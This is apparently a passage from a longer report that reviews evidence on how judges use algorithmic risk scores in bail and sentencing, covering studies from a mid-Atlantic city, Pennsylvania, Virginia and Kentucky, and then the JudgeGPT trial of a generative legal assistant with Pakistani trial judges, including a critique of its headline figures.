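The Dane County judges did better than the recommendations they overrode. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that most bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city did worse. The paper covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The city had built its tool from local records. Judges saw scores from 1 to 6 for the risk that a defendant would miss court and the risk of a new crime, along with a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

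Detaining more people reduces misconduct, whether or not the judge is good at predicting it. The researchers therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. To estimate how detained people would have behaved, they used the records of lenient judges, who had released nearly everyone with similar scores.

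By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random. Of the people they released, 15.9% missed court or faced a new arrest, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the judges had released everybody. Total misconduct might not have fallen in that case, because more people would have been free to commit it.

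The margin of error on the 69% estimate runs from about 41% to 97%. The successful 10% amounts to about six judges, and the margin of error on that estimate includes zero. But judges who beat the algorithm in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second half, so luck is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and gave similar weight to the facts it used, such as prior arrests. They differed in how they used the rest of the pretrial report. The worse judges were less likely than the better ones to release people who had no telephone or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. The worse judges were also more likely to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or whom a pretrial officer had flagged as a threat, even though both facts predicted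 misconduct.

The worse judges also reacted more to dramatic events. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for the unrelated defendants who came next fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and defendants' finances, and the worse judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. Experience, party and sex did not predict which judges did well, but former police officers were less likely to be in the better group.

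Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates are too imprecise to rate most individual judges. This makes it risky for a court to let only the best judges override the risk score while requiring the rest to follow it. A court could more safely use the findings to teach all its judges which facts to ignore.

Several differences may explain why judges made better decisions than the tool in Dane County but worse ones in the mid-Atlantic city. The city used a tool built for its own defendants, while the PSA was developed elsewhere and predicted poorly in Dane County. The city's judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn anything useful from the defence. The studies also measured different things. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm that released the same number of people, so they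 ignored any difference in severity. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the PSA's recommendations unchanged and counted the severity of those recommendations against the tool.

### Experiments with advice

Researchers can control advice more closely in a laboratory, though usually with volunteers instead of judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe two such studies from 2019. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that participants who received an algorithm's advice changed their predictions in only 7% of cases. Green and Chen found that people who saw a risk score predicted better than people who didn't, but still much worse than the score alone. The score reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, but its effect on predictions for high-risk defendants differed by race. A score that treats racial groups equally can therefore still lead to unequal decisions if people respond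 to it differently depending on the defendant's race.

Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) found a similar problem with wealth in an experiment on 340 judges. The judges read about a defendant who was either relatively poor or relatively well off, and some also received risk information. The information made them less likely to imprison the well-off defendant but more likely to imprison the poor one. Perhaps a judge who would otherwise see poverty as a reason for sympathy sees it as a sign of danger after reading about risk. Starr's students, who became harsher towards an unemployed thief after seeing his score, may have reacted the same way. Both experiments used written cases, so the effect may be smaller at a real hearing, where the defendant's lawyer can respond.

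### Pennsylvania's tool and the judges who ignored it

Pennsylvania tried to prevent such reactions by hiding the score. In 2010 its legislature ordered the state's sentencing commission to build a risk tool that would help judges find candidates for alternatives to prison. The tool adds up points for age, sex, prior convictions, the current offence and any juvenile record. The total, from 0 to 18, estimates the risk of a new conviction within three years. Someone under 21 gets 5 points for age, and someone over 49 gets none.

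*Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) describes how public opposition changed the tool. Between 2017 and 2019, the commission received more than 100 statements about it, nearly all hostile. An early version showed the judge the defendant's score and where it fell among other people's scores. The final version, in use since July 2020, prints "Additional Information" on the sentencing form if the risk is low or high, and "NA" if it is in between. "Additional Information" means that the judge should consider ordering more information, typically a pre-sentence report, which judges in Pennsylvania do not order in every case. *Legitimacy and Risk Assessment at Sentencing* (2025) likewise describes the tool as a guide to which cases need further evaluation.

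A judge who has to find out more about a defendant is less likely to treat a group's average as a fact about that person. But the same two words appear for the safest and the riskiest people, so a judge can't tell from them whether to look for reasons to be lenient or reasons to worry. One judge told Pruss that people know it is "the risk tool" and may take the message as a hint that the defendant is dangerous.

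In practice, few judges noticed the message. Pruss interviewed 15 of them in five counties, along with probation officers and commission staff. Only two judges regularly looked at the recommendation, and neither could recall a case in which it had affected whether they ordered a report. Five called the tool useless or worthless. Pruss had approached 86 judges, and those who agreed to talk were probably more interested in such tools than most. The commission's own figures are consistent with the interviews, since judges ordered reports no more often after the tool was introduced.

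The judges had practical reasons. Most already had a fixed habit, such as ordering a report after every trial or almost never ordering one, and saw no need to change it. In Philadelphia and Allegheny counties, the two most populous, the reports mostly contained things a judge could learn by talking to the defendant. A report could also take 60 days or more, which a low-risk person facing a short sentence might spend in jail. One judge refused to make a defendant wait eight more weeks "because some computer program said so."

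Many judges also did not know where to find the recommendation. One did not believe the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check. The commission had planned six months of training, but the pandemic disrupted it. Pruss interviewed one judge who was attending an online training session at the same time.

General distrust of computers is a weaker explanation for why judges ignored the risk score. About half the judges worried that a formula would ignore a defendant's humanity, and some feared racial bias, but most wanted more data when they sentenced. Some asked how different sentences affect reoffending, and others wanted an assessment of the defendant's needs or the calculation behind the score. Some judges who supported other risk tools still ignored this one.

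Outside auditors predicted in 2019 that the tool would lead counties to order reports at more similar rates, but they assumed that judges would follow every recommendation. They could have learned that this was unlikely by asking a few judges how they used the reports.

### Choosing what the judge sees

| Choice | What it may improve | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Show a probability instead of a label | The judge sees how uncertain the prediction is | She may ignore a number she can't interpret |
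| Add a recommendation | She knows what the court wants her to do with the score | She may follow it to avoid blame |
| Record her view before showing the score | Her first view does not depend on the number | She may refuse to change it |
| Require written reasons for overrides | Others can check her reasons | She may follow bad advice to save work |
| Train judges | They know what the score predicts | They may forget or never attend |

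A label can make two people with nearly the same risk look very different. In the mid-Atlantic city, the program converted detailed point totals into scores from 1 to 6. At the line between 5 and 6 for new crime, where the recommendation changed from release to detain, the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points, even though people just above and just below the line had almost the same risk. Printing a percentage would avoid this jump, but some of the Pennsylvania judges wanted plain words such as "high" or "low". A court could avoid the jump and still use plain words by stating that, of 100 local people with this score, 30 were convicted of a new violent felony within three years and 70 were not, and giving the figure for all defendants beside it. Neither study compared these formats, so a court should test them on its own judges first.

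The evidence on recommendations is better because Kentucky added them to a score that judges already had. According to Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023), which summarizes the design of a study by the economist Albright, bail judges saw risk scores without recommendations until June 2011, when they began to receive recommendations only for people whose scores fell below a cut-off. Albright found that a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Better predictions cannot explain the change, because the judges had the same scores as before. Albright suggests that a recommendation protects judges from blame if someone they release commits a crime. But Pruss reports that Kentucky's judges rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

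Fear of blame can also make judges harsher. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Defendants' misconduct barely changed. Both findings support the rule in the example specification for a diversion tool that the judge hears only about people who meet the cut-off. This rule supports judges who want to be lenient without giving those who fear bad publicity an official recommendation of prison to cite.

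The main reason to have judges record a provisional sentence before seeing the score is the anchoring effect seen in experiments with judges. A judge who does this has at least formed one view without the score. The record would also show exactly which decisions the score changed, whereas the Dane County researchers could only estimate this by comparing groups. But people tend to stick to an answer once they have given it. If the participants who changed only 7% of their predictions are a guide, judges using this method might reject good advice along with bad. Starr's objection to withholding scores also applies, since judges may inflate the provisional sentence. A court could begin by using the method in a random sample of cases.

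Written reasons would help a court find overrides based on a missing telephone or an out-of-state address. They also make disagreeing with the tool more work than agreeing with it, which is dangerous if the tool is wrong. In the immigration agency, pressure from supervisors pushed officers towards detention even after the tool had stopped recommending release. The example diversion tool requires reasons only from a judge who refuses diversion to someone who qualifies, so the extra work discourages needless prison sentences but not leniency. A court that asks for reasons should also read some of them, since a judge who learns that nobody does will soon write the same reason every time.

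Training is necessary, as Pennsylvania found, but knowing how a tool works does not guarantee that a judge will override it well. All the judges in the mid-Atlantic city had received training on its scoring system, and most still did worse than the algorithm. They may have needed feedback more than instruction, since feedback greatly improved predictions of violent crime in the experiments by Lin and colleagues. A court could send each judge a yearly list of the people she diverted against the tool's advice and what they did afterwards. But it could not show her what the people she sent to prison would have done if diverted, so she would still find it harder to tell when she had been too severe.

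## Measuring what a risk score does to sentences

In Dane County, researchers could measure the effect of a score because judges saw it only in randomly chosen cases. Virginia, the best-studied place where judges use a score at sentencing, introduced its tool across most of the state on a single day, so researchers had to choose a comparison group to represent defendants sentenced without it. That choice largely determines what each study can show, and two teams using Virginia's records have reached different conclusions about whether judges should follow the tool.

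### Virginia's tool

Virginia abolished parole in 1994 and required prisoners to serve at least 85% of their sentences. According to *Assessing Risk*, longer stays for violent offenders threatened the prison system with financial "collapse". The legislature therefore turned to risk assessment to free beds, aiming to divert 25% of nonviolent offenders from prison.

The state's sentencing commission built the tool from the records of 1,500 nonviolent offenders. It predicts whether a person will be convicted of a new felony within three years of returning to the community. The original version gave points for age, sex, employment, marital status, the current offence and criminal record. After a pilot in six judicial circuits, the commission launched a revised version statewide on 1 July 2002.

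According to Stevenson and Doleac, people were eligible if they had a conviction for a drug offence, larceny or fraud, no violent conviction past or present, and a guideline recommendation of jail or prison. The commission set the cut-off to select the 25% with the lowest scores. A box on their front sheet read "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". If the guidelines recommended more than 12 months, a shorter jail term also counted as diversion, so "diversion" has a broader meaning in Virginia than elsewhere.

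Judges were free to ignore the diversion recommendations, and followed 44% of them in the first two years. According to *Judging Risk*, 46% of eligible offenders scored as low risk in 2016, and 42% of those received an alternative sentence. About half the judges in a statewide survey said they always or almost always considered the score.

### Comparing people on either side of the cut-off

A defendant who scores one point below the cut-off is hardly different from one who scores one point above it, but only the first gets the recommendation. If sentences change sharply at the cut-off, the recommendation is the likely cause. Economists call this method regression discontinuity.

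The method fails if officials adjust scores to get the result they want. A prosecutor who thought a defendant deserved probation might leave out a point, and defendants just below the cut-off would then differ from those just above it in ways the records do not show. Stevenson and Doleac looked for signs of this and found no obvious clustering of scores beside the cut-off, and no jump there in age, race, sex, offence, recent convictions or recommended sentence.

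Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 working paper found that people just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and that their sentences were about 23% shorter. The *Online Appendix* (2023), which accompanies the version published in 2024, gives the difference in sentence length as 1.75 months, or about 16% of the 10.7-month average. The margin of error runs from about 0.2 to 3.3 months. The figure in months is easier to interpret because the 23% comes from a mathematical scale that gives extra weight to the difference between no jail time and a little.

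So judges, or the prosecutors who negotiated pleas with them, did respond to the recommendation. But this comparison cannot show whether the tool reduced imprisonment, because the tool was also in use when the people just above the line were sentenced. Suppose judges used to imprison 80% of people on both sides. With the tool, they imprison 77% of those just below the line and 83% of those just above it, because they treat the lack of a recommendation as a warning. The difference at the cut-off is 6 points, but the total number of people sent to prison has not changed.

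### Comparing sentences before and after adoption

To find the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible defendants before and after July 2002. Sentences might have changed that year anyway, so they subtracted the change among people who were not eligible:

effect = (eligible after − eligible before) − (ineligible after − ineligible before)

For example, if the imprisonment rate fell from 79% to 78% among eligible people and from 50% to 48% among the others, the estimated effect would be −1 − (−2), or an increase of 1 percentage point. Someone who looked only at eligible people would instead conclude that the risk score had slightly reduced imprisonment.

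This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. Nobody can prove that, but the researchers found that the groups had followed similar trends beforehand. The number of eligible cases also did not jump in 2002, as it might have if prosecutors had changed their charges in response to the tool.

They also included everyone who appeared eligible, although staff had filled in the scoring form for only about 70% of them. Staff were less likely to fill it in when the lawyers had already agreed on a sentence. Comparing people with and without a completed form would therefore have mixed the tool's effect with the effect of those deals.

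The published estimates cover 64,675 cases from fiscal years 2001 to 2004:

| Outcome | Estimated effect of adopting the tool | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to jail or prison | +1.0 points | −0.7 to +2.7 |
| Sentence length | +4% | −0.4% to +9% |
| New felony conviction within 3 years of sentencing | +0.8 points | −0.3 to +1.9 |
| New felony conviction within 3 years of release | +1.6 points | +0.4 to +2.7 |

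The tool therefore did not noticeably reduce imprisonment, and a fall of even one percentage point is unlikely. American Constitution Society (2018) reports the same result as a simple comparison, with a diversion rate of 34% before adoption and 33% after it. If judges had followed every recommendation, diversion could have risen by up to 25%.

The tool did not make the public safer either. The working paper found a statistically significant increase of one percentage point in new convictions. In the published version, the increase is slightly smaller and could be due to chance. It is still significant when convictions are counted from release, but the researchers tested many measures of reoffending, so one result could be significant by chance. An early hint of fewer new charges after five to seven years disappeared in the published figures. These results do not prove that the tool increased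 crime, but they make it unlikely that it reduced crime as much as simulations of other tools had predicted.

A court's need for both comparisons is even clearer with Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders, which could only raise the recommended range. At the first cut-off, people with the higher rating received sentences about 34% longer. Yet after the state adopted the tool, sentences for rape fell by about 24% overall. Judges seem to have treated a low score as a reason for leniency, though nobody had intended it to be one. Several told the researchers that a low score would protect them if the person reoffended.

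### Why the tool did not reduce reoffending

Crime should fall if judges hold the same number of people but choose riskier ones. Judges moved in that direction in the working paper, where sentences rose by about 10% for the fifth of defendants with the highest predicted scores and fell by about 7% for the fifth with the lowest.

This achieved so little partly because the score was a weak predictor. Its AUC was 0.579, not far above the 0.5 of guessing. The review of sentencing tools described earlier had found no eligible independent test of Virginia's, so this result fills a gap. Stevenson and Doleac then built a machine-learning model with many more facts, including race. Its AUC was 0.591, so better software would hardly have helped. They point out that everyone in the sample had committed a fairly minor nonviolent offence. Ranking similar people is harder than telling a 70-year-old released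 after decades in prison from a 19-year-old drug offender.

In 2013 Virginia revised the tool and dropped employment and marital status. The researchers saw no resulting change in imprisonment, racial disparities or reoffending. This agrees with the earlier evidence that leaving out such facts makes little difference, but it is a weak test because judges often ignore the tool.

Another possible reason is that prison made high-risk people more likely to reoffend after release, offsetting the crimes it prevented while they were inside. The working paper found no sign of this. People just above the cut-off, who were more likely to be locked up, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years of sentencing and 6 points less likely within seven. The difference in convictions was not significant. Similarly, Rose and Shemtov (2021) found that people given a year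 in prison were 8.5% less likely to have been arrested for a new felony within eight years of sentencing.

Judges also used the tool less over time. The jump in sentences at the cut-off was largest in the first two years and had shrunk by the third, so an evaluation that stopped after a year would have measured the tool's influence at its peak. Over the longer run, the share of people recommended for diversion who received it fell from 45–50% to 35–40%.

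### Effects by age and race

Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, while five or more past terms in jail or prison added only 9. Judges partly offset this. Among people with the same score, recommended sentence and judge, those under 23 received sentences about 23% shorter than older defendants did.

The tool still hurt people under 23. After its adoption, their sentences lengthened by about 0.9 months, and their chance of jail or prison rose by about 4 percentage points relative to older people. The statewide average barely moved, so a court that looked only at that average would have missed this.

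Among defendants with the same recommended sentence, white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to score as low risk. Even among defendants with the same score, recommended sentence and judge, Black defendants received sentences about 13% longer than other defendants, nearly all of whom were white. But judges had also treated Black defendants more harshly before they had the tool, and Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that adopting it widened the racial gap statewide. They estimated an increase in sentence length of 0.6 months for Black defendants, which could be due to chance.

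More worryingly, the working paper found that among the half of judges who responded most to the recommendation, Black defendants' sentences lengthened by about 17% relative to white defendants'. The researchers call this a red flag rather than a general finding, because their measure of which judges responded most was rough and those judges may have differed in other ways. A state that plans to make judges follow a tool more closely should still take the result seriously.

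### What full compliance would have done

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool. First they had to decide what following it meant. The recommendation did not specify whether someone facing prison should get probation or a shorter jail term, and the tool recommended nothing at all for people above the cut-off. The published appendix tries four versions:

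| Sentence for low-risk people | Sentence for everyone else | Change in share sent to jail or prison | Relative change for people under 23 | Relative change for Black defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jail or prison | As the judge decided | −19 points | +12 points | +3 points |
| No jail, or 12 months if the guidelines called for prison | As the judge decided | −7 points | +8 points | 0 points |
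| No jail, or 12 months if the guidelines called for prison | Average for their score and recommended sentence | +5 points | +11 points | −2 points |
| No jail or prison | Average for their score and recommended sentence | −7 points | +16 points | +1 point |

The third version probably increases imprisonment because it replaces individual sentences with averages. If one person receives probation and another receives ten months, the simulation gives both five months, so both go to jail.

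In every version, young people's disadvantage relative to older people is two to four times what it was in reality. The racial results change sign between versions, and none is clearly different from zero. The published article concludes that strict compliance would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for the young. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai quote it as also listing "a small increase in recidivism" among the drawbacks. A legislature could reasonably accept that trade-off, but it should not expect the tool to reduce both incarceration and crime.

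These simulations assume that judges follow the tool. *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tries to be more realistic by letting simulated judges ignore advice as often as the real ones did. It tests redesigned scores on 22,433 Virginia sentences by 206 judges. But it has to assume that judges would treat a new tool exactly as they treated the old one, and the decline in use over time is a reason to doubt that.

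### The Tulane study

Yi-Jen Ho, Wael Jabar and Yifan Zhang studied the same tool and reached more optimistic conclusions. Their paper was still a working paper when Tulane University's *Research Notes* (2023) reported that it had won an award. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) summarises the paper's results from more than 50,000 convictions. Recommendations made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. Jail terms fell by nearly a month on average.

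These findings need not contradict those of Stevenson and Doleac. The announcement reports outcomes for people who received a recommendation, and in the comparison at the cut-off, such people also did better than those who narrowly missed one. The findings would conflict only if the Tulane team had found that Virginia imprisoned fewer eligible people overall than it would have without the tool, and the announcement does not report that.

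The recommendations also narrowed the gap between men's and women's sentences, according to Tulane University. Judges treated Black and white defendants about equally based on the score alone, but when the tool recommended an alternative to jail, they refused it more often for Black defendants. Black offenders were 6% less likely than similar white offenders to receive an alternative, and their jail terms averaged a month longer.

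In their working paper, Stevenson and Doleac instead found the clearer racial gap among defendants who were not recommended for diversion. Black defendants in that group were about 3 percentage points less likely than others to be diverted, a statistically significant difference. Among those recommended for diversion, the gap was 1.5 points, which could be chance. Both teams found that judges were harsher on Black defendants than on others with comparable scores, so that finding looks sound, although it is unclear which group of defendants the gap affects. Albright found the same kind of gap in Kentucky's bail decisions.

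### How selection can imitate success

The Tulane announcement's boldest claim is that following the tool's advice reduces both incarceration and reoffending. Its evidence comes from comparing defendants for whom the tool recommended alternatives to incarceration. About 14% reoffended when the judge followed that recommendation, compared with 25.7% when the judge chose incarceration.

The judge, however, chose who went into each group. Imagine 1,000 people whom the tool recommends for diversion. Of these, 450 have something in their favour that the score leaves out, such as a place in drug treatment or a family willing to house them, and 10% of them will reoffend whatever the sentence. The other 550 have no such support, and 30% of them will reoffend whatever the sentence. The judge hears about these circumstances in court and mostly diverts people who have support:

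| | With support | Without support | Total | Reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted | 320 | 80 | 400 | 32 + 24 = 56 (14%) |
| Jailed | 130 | 470 | 600 | 13 + 141 = 154 (25.7%) |

This reproduces the Tulane figures, even though the sentence has no effect on anyone in the example. If the judge had followed the advice every time, the judge would have diverted all 1,000 people, and 210 would still have reoffended. The contrast would be evidence that the judge was good at spotting risk the tool had missed.

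Real judges may not sort people as well as the judge in the example, who diverts 71% of people with support and only 15% of those without it. The studies of bail described earlier found that many judges made predictions worse when they departed from a score. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that their own machine-learning score did not help explain which recommendations judges rejected. So jail may account for part of the gap, for instance by causing people to lose their jobs.

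But the comparison at the cut-off suggests the opposite. Which side of the cut-off people fell on was close to chance, and those more likely to go to jail had fewer new charges, even seven years later. That result applies only to people near the cut-off, and jail might still do more harm than good for those with the very lowest scores. Still, it is better evidence about cause and effect than a comparison of groups that judges picked.

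The announcement gives the two reoffending rates without mentioning any adjustment for differences between the groups. Adjusting for criminal record and offence would help, but could not remove differences that only the judge saw. A stronger test would use courts that assign cases to judges at random. If people sent to lenient judges, who accept more recommendations, reoffend less than similar people sent to strict judges, that would be some evidence that following the advice reduces reoffending. Without such evidence, a court should not conclude from the 14% and 25.7% rates that diversion itself prevents crime.

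### Evidence from other tools

Virginia's disappointing results are not unusual. Viljoen and colleagues (2019) reviewed 22 studies of what happened when courts and agencies adopted risk tools for detention, sentencing or release, covering about 1.4 million people. On average, adoption was associated with less use of custody and slightly less reoffending. When the reviewers removed the studies with a high risk of bias, neither result was statistically significant. They found too little research to say how the tools affected racial disparities.

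A simple before-and-after study can easily make a risk score look more effective than it is. A county that adopts one often hires more probation staff or opens a treatment centre in the same year, and the measured effect includes the effects of those changes.

### A plan to settle before launch

A court introducing the diversion tool described earlier could avoid most of these problems by deciding in advance how it will judge the results. Officials who choose the measure afterwards can nearly always find one that makes the tool look good.

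Random assignment gives the best comparison group. The simplest version shows judges the recommendation in a random half of eligible cases, but a judge who sees it in some cases may start applying its logic in the others. Randomly assigning whole courts or judges avoids this but requires more cases. If each judge hears m cases, and a share r of the variation in outcomes comes from differences between judges, the sample must be larger by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r. With 100 cases per judge and r at 2%, the sample must be about three times as large. A state that wants the tool everywhere can instead introduce it in different courts on randomly chosen dates and use the courts still waiting as the comparison group.

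Staff should calculate the score in every eligible case, including those where the judge will not see it. Virginia had no scores for people sentenced before 2002, so Stevenson and Doleac had to estimate them. The court should also record whether the judge opened the recommendation. Pruss found that most judges she interviewed in Pennsylvania did not look at it. Without that record, researchers there could not tell whether the tool had no effect because it was useless or because judges did not read it.

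An evaluation should first measure two outcomes, the share of all eligible people sent to jail or prison and the share convicted of a new violent felony within three years of sentencing. The three years should start at sentencing because people diverted from jail can commit crimes during the time they would have been locked up, and those crimes harm the public. A second count starting at release would show whether jail changed people's later behaviour. The court should publish both outcomes by age, race and sex, along with days in custody.

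**Sample size.** The table shows how many people a trial needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, if it assigns cases individually. The starting rates are close to Virginia's before it adopted a risk score.

| Change the court wants to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Jail or prison falls from 78% to 73% | about 1,200 |
| New felony convictions fall from 16% to 14% | about 5,000 |
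| New felony convictions fall from 16% to 15% | about 20,500 |

The Virginia courts in the study had about 7,500 eligible cases in fiscal year 2001. At that rate, they could have tested the first effect in four months. Testing the last would have taken five and a half years, plus three more to see who reoffended. If the courts assigned judges instead of cases, they might have to triple these numbers. A small county would need to join with others to run such a trial.

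**Stopping rule.** The specification allowed at most 3 new violent felony convictions for every 100 people diverted. If the true rate were 3%, a court that had diverted 500 people would expect 15 convictions and would see 24 or more only about 2% of the time. The court could agree to suspend diversion under the tool if the count reached 24. Convictions take years, so the court should watch new violent charges in the meantime.

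Under the specification, the court would also drop the tool if imprisonment had not fallen after two years. A fall could have other causes, such as more lenient prosecutors, so the test should be whether imprisonment is lower than in the comparison group, and by how much. The court should also set in advance the dates on which it will check the results. If it tests them five times and applies the usual 5% significance threshold each time, a tool with no effect has about a 14% chance of appearing to have one.

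## Using generative AI for legal research, summaries and drafts

Unlike a risk score, an AI assistant that finds cases or drafts orders can be useful without changing a defendant's sentence, because it saves time. In a survey of American state courts by Thomson Reuters (2025), a company that sells legal AI, 48% of court professionals said they did not have enough time to get their work done. They predicted that AI would save them up to nine hours a week within five years.

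A court can use the time AI saves to give each defendant more attention or to handle more cases. But a judge who reads a summary instead of the file may save some of that time by giving the case less attention.

### How easily a judge can check the result

AI saves a judge the time a task used to take, minus the time she now spends checking the output. Tidying text is the easiest task to check, because she wrote the original and can compare the two versions. She still has to watch for small changes of meaning, such as "may have threatened the cashier" becoming "threatened the cashier".

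Omissions in an AI-generated summary are harder for a judge to catch than false statements. She can check a statement against the relevant page of the file, but to find what was left out she has to read the whole file, so the summary no longer saves her time.

Legal research falls in between. It takes a minute to confirm that a case exists and ten or twenty to confirm that it supports the point, and both checks are necessary. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) includes a federal judge's account of a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Of the 11 cases the tool cited, 10 were fake. Tools that search a real legal database mostly avoid citing fake cases, but they can still misstate what a case decided or miss one that supports the opposite conclusion.

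A judge who uses AI to draft the reasons for a sentence needs to check more than accuracy, because every statement in the draft may be true and the reasons may still have had nothing to do with the judge's decision. A proposed sentence is the hardest output to check, because the judge can only tell whether 80 months is right for a particular robber by deciding the case.

### The JudgeGPT trial

The first large field experiment with a generative assistant in a national court system took place in Pakistan. The country has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and 1.86 million cases were pending in its district courts in 2024. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) tested JudgeGPT, an assistant the researchers built with the country's judiciary, with 1,559 volunteer trial judges, about half of all trial judges in Pakistan, in 118 courts.

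JudgeGPT combines OpenAI's GPT-4 models with a search program. When a judge types a question, the program searches 128,292 court decisions and 943 statutes for matching words and passes the ten best extracts to the model. The model then writes an answer with footnotes that open the extracts, so the judge can easily check the citations. Because the program matches words, a search for "toy gun" may miss a decision about an "imitation firearm".

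The researchers randomly assigned the judges to three groups:

| Judges | JudgeGPT | Training | Average prompts per judge after 40 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,197 | Yes | Six 90-minute lessons on using it in court work, with practice | More than 200 |
| 180 | Yes | General course on technology and law | Fewer than 50 |
| 182 | No | Same general course | None |

The targeted training covered which tasks suit a language model and how to check its answers against the sources. Judges who had it used the assistant, JudgeGPT, about four times as much as those who had only the general course. But the number of people who used JudgeGPT at least once in a month fell from 692 in March 2025 to 234 in May 2026, when 1,531 people had accounts.

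The result that attracted most attention was an estimated increase in the number of cases courts resolved. In a district where 20% of judges, the median share, had received both JudgeGPT and targeted training, courts resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3% of the average district's total of about 29,200. Where 6.7% of judges had received both, the estimated increase was about 616 cases.

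### How far to trust the case figures

This estimate comes from comparing districts, not the three randomized groups. Pakistan publishes case totals by district, not by judge, and the latest figures available stopped at the end of 2024, before the control group had started its course. Mehmood and colleagues therefore calculated the share of each district's judges who had trained in the first wave, in March 2024, and compared the change in resolved cases between districts with larger and smaller shares.

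The order in which volunteers trained was random, but the number of volunteers in each district was not. A district with many volunteers may also have had an energetic chief judge who was already clearing the backlog. The researchers found no significant differences between the districts beforehand, which makes this less of a concern. But Pakistan's courts closed 4.96 million cases in 2024, 50% more than in 2023, and most judges did not have JudgeGPT, so something else was speeding up the courts. If it did more in the districts with more trained judges, the estimate of JudgeGPT's effect includes that difference.

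The size of the effect is also hard to believe. The researchers calculate that each trained judge resolved about 38 more cases a month than the usual 115. Judges in the first wave sent about 28 prompts each per month over the first six months, so if JudgeGPT use alone explained the increase, each prompt would have had to produce more than one extra resolved case on average. Training may have improved judges' working habits in other ways, but those improvements would have had to be large to account for the difference.

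The paper's summary statistics also list the share of trained judges in a district as averaging 1.68 and reaching 48, although a share cannot exceed 1. This may be a mislabelled row, but the researchers need to explain it because their main estimate depends on that variable. When they used the number of trained judges instead of the share, resolved cases still rose, though with all the controls the result was significant only at the looser 10% level. Their registered plan had named faster case disposal as an aim, but they added the court records to their list of outcomes later. A court can reasonably conclude that the assistant may help clear cases, but it should not rely on the 6.3% estimate when planning.

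According to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, most of the gains disappear without targeted training. The trial shows this only for usage, because the researchers could not estimate case output for the group with general training. The article also argues that newer models would do better than GPT-4. They would probably produce better research and drafts, but they would not help judges who have stopped logging in.

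### Appeals, writing and the cost of a faster court

If judges had rushed, appeals might have risen. They fell slightly, by less than 1% of the usual rate of 19 per 1,000 resolved cases, and the change could easily be chance. But these figures provide almost no evidence about criminal cases, because the average district recorded about 460 civil appeals a year and only 10 criminal ones. They also cover only appeals within the district courts, and reversals by higher courts will take years to appear.

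The researchers also collected about 4,000 judgments that judges had submitted as coursework. An AI detector found more machine-written text in the judgments of those who had used JudgeGPT. Length and readability did not change. To assess quality, the researchers had an LLM choose the better of two judgments by the same judge, one written before the course and one after, without telling it which was which. It chose the later one about 59% of the time for judges with targeted training and 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers repeated 90 of these comparisons and agreed with the LLM about as often as with each other, roughly 70% of the time. The improvement was only weakly statistically significant, and one of the researchers' tests could not rule out zero improvement.

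None of this shows whether sentences became better or fairer. The main figure combines civil and criminal cases. A separate analysis in the appendix found increases in both, but a resolved criminal case may have ended in a conviction, an acquittal or a dismissal, and the researchers had no data on sentence lengths. They checked the wording of judgments for bias against women and in favour of Muslims and found no significant change, but a judge can write in neutral language and still give one group longer sentences.

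Judges in the trial reported spending about 16 hours a week on legal research and writing, and this did not change noticeably. That is about 37 minutes per case at 115 cases a month, and about 27 minutes at 153. If the case estimate is right, judges used the time they saved to decide more cases and spent less time on each. For an accused person waiting in jail, a quicker decision may be worth losing ten minutes of a judge's attention, but in a court without a backlog, the lost attention would outweigh the gain in speed.

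Mehmood and colleagues estimate that JudgeGPT saves a net $38.50 for every dollar spent on it. They reason that eight judges could do the work of ten if each resolved 153.5 cases a month instead of 115. Employing two fewer judges, at $12,323 a year each, would save $24,646. Running JudgeGPT for the other eight would cost $624, so the net saving would be $24,022, or 38.5 times the cost. If the running cost were roughly tripled, the net saving would still be $11.80 per dollar.

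No court cut any posts, and the calculation excludes the cost of building the tool, training judges and supporting them. The calculation also depends on the doubtful estimate of 38 extra cases a month. A stronger argument is that the tool costs only $78 per active judge per year to run. That is 0.6% of a judge's salary, so the tool would cover its running costs by saving each judge about 15 minutes a week.

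### How often judges asked the assistant to decide

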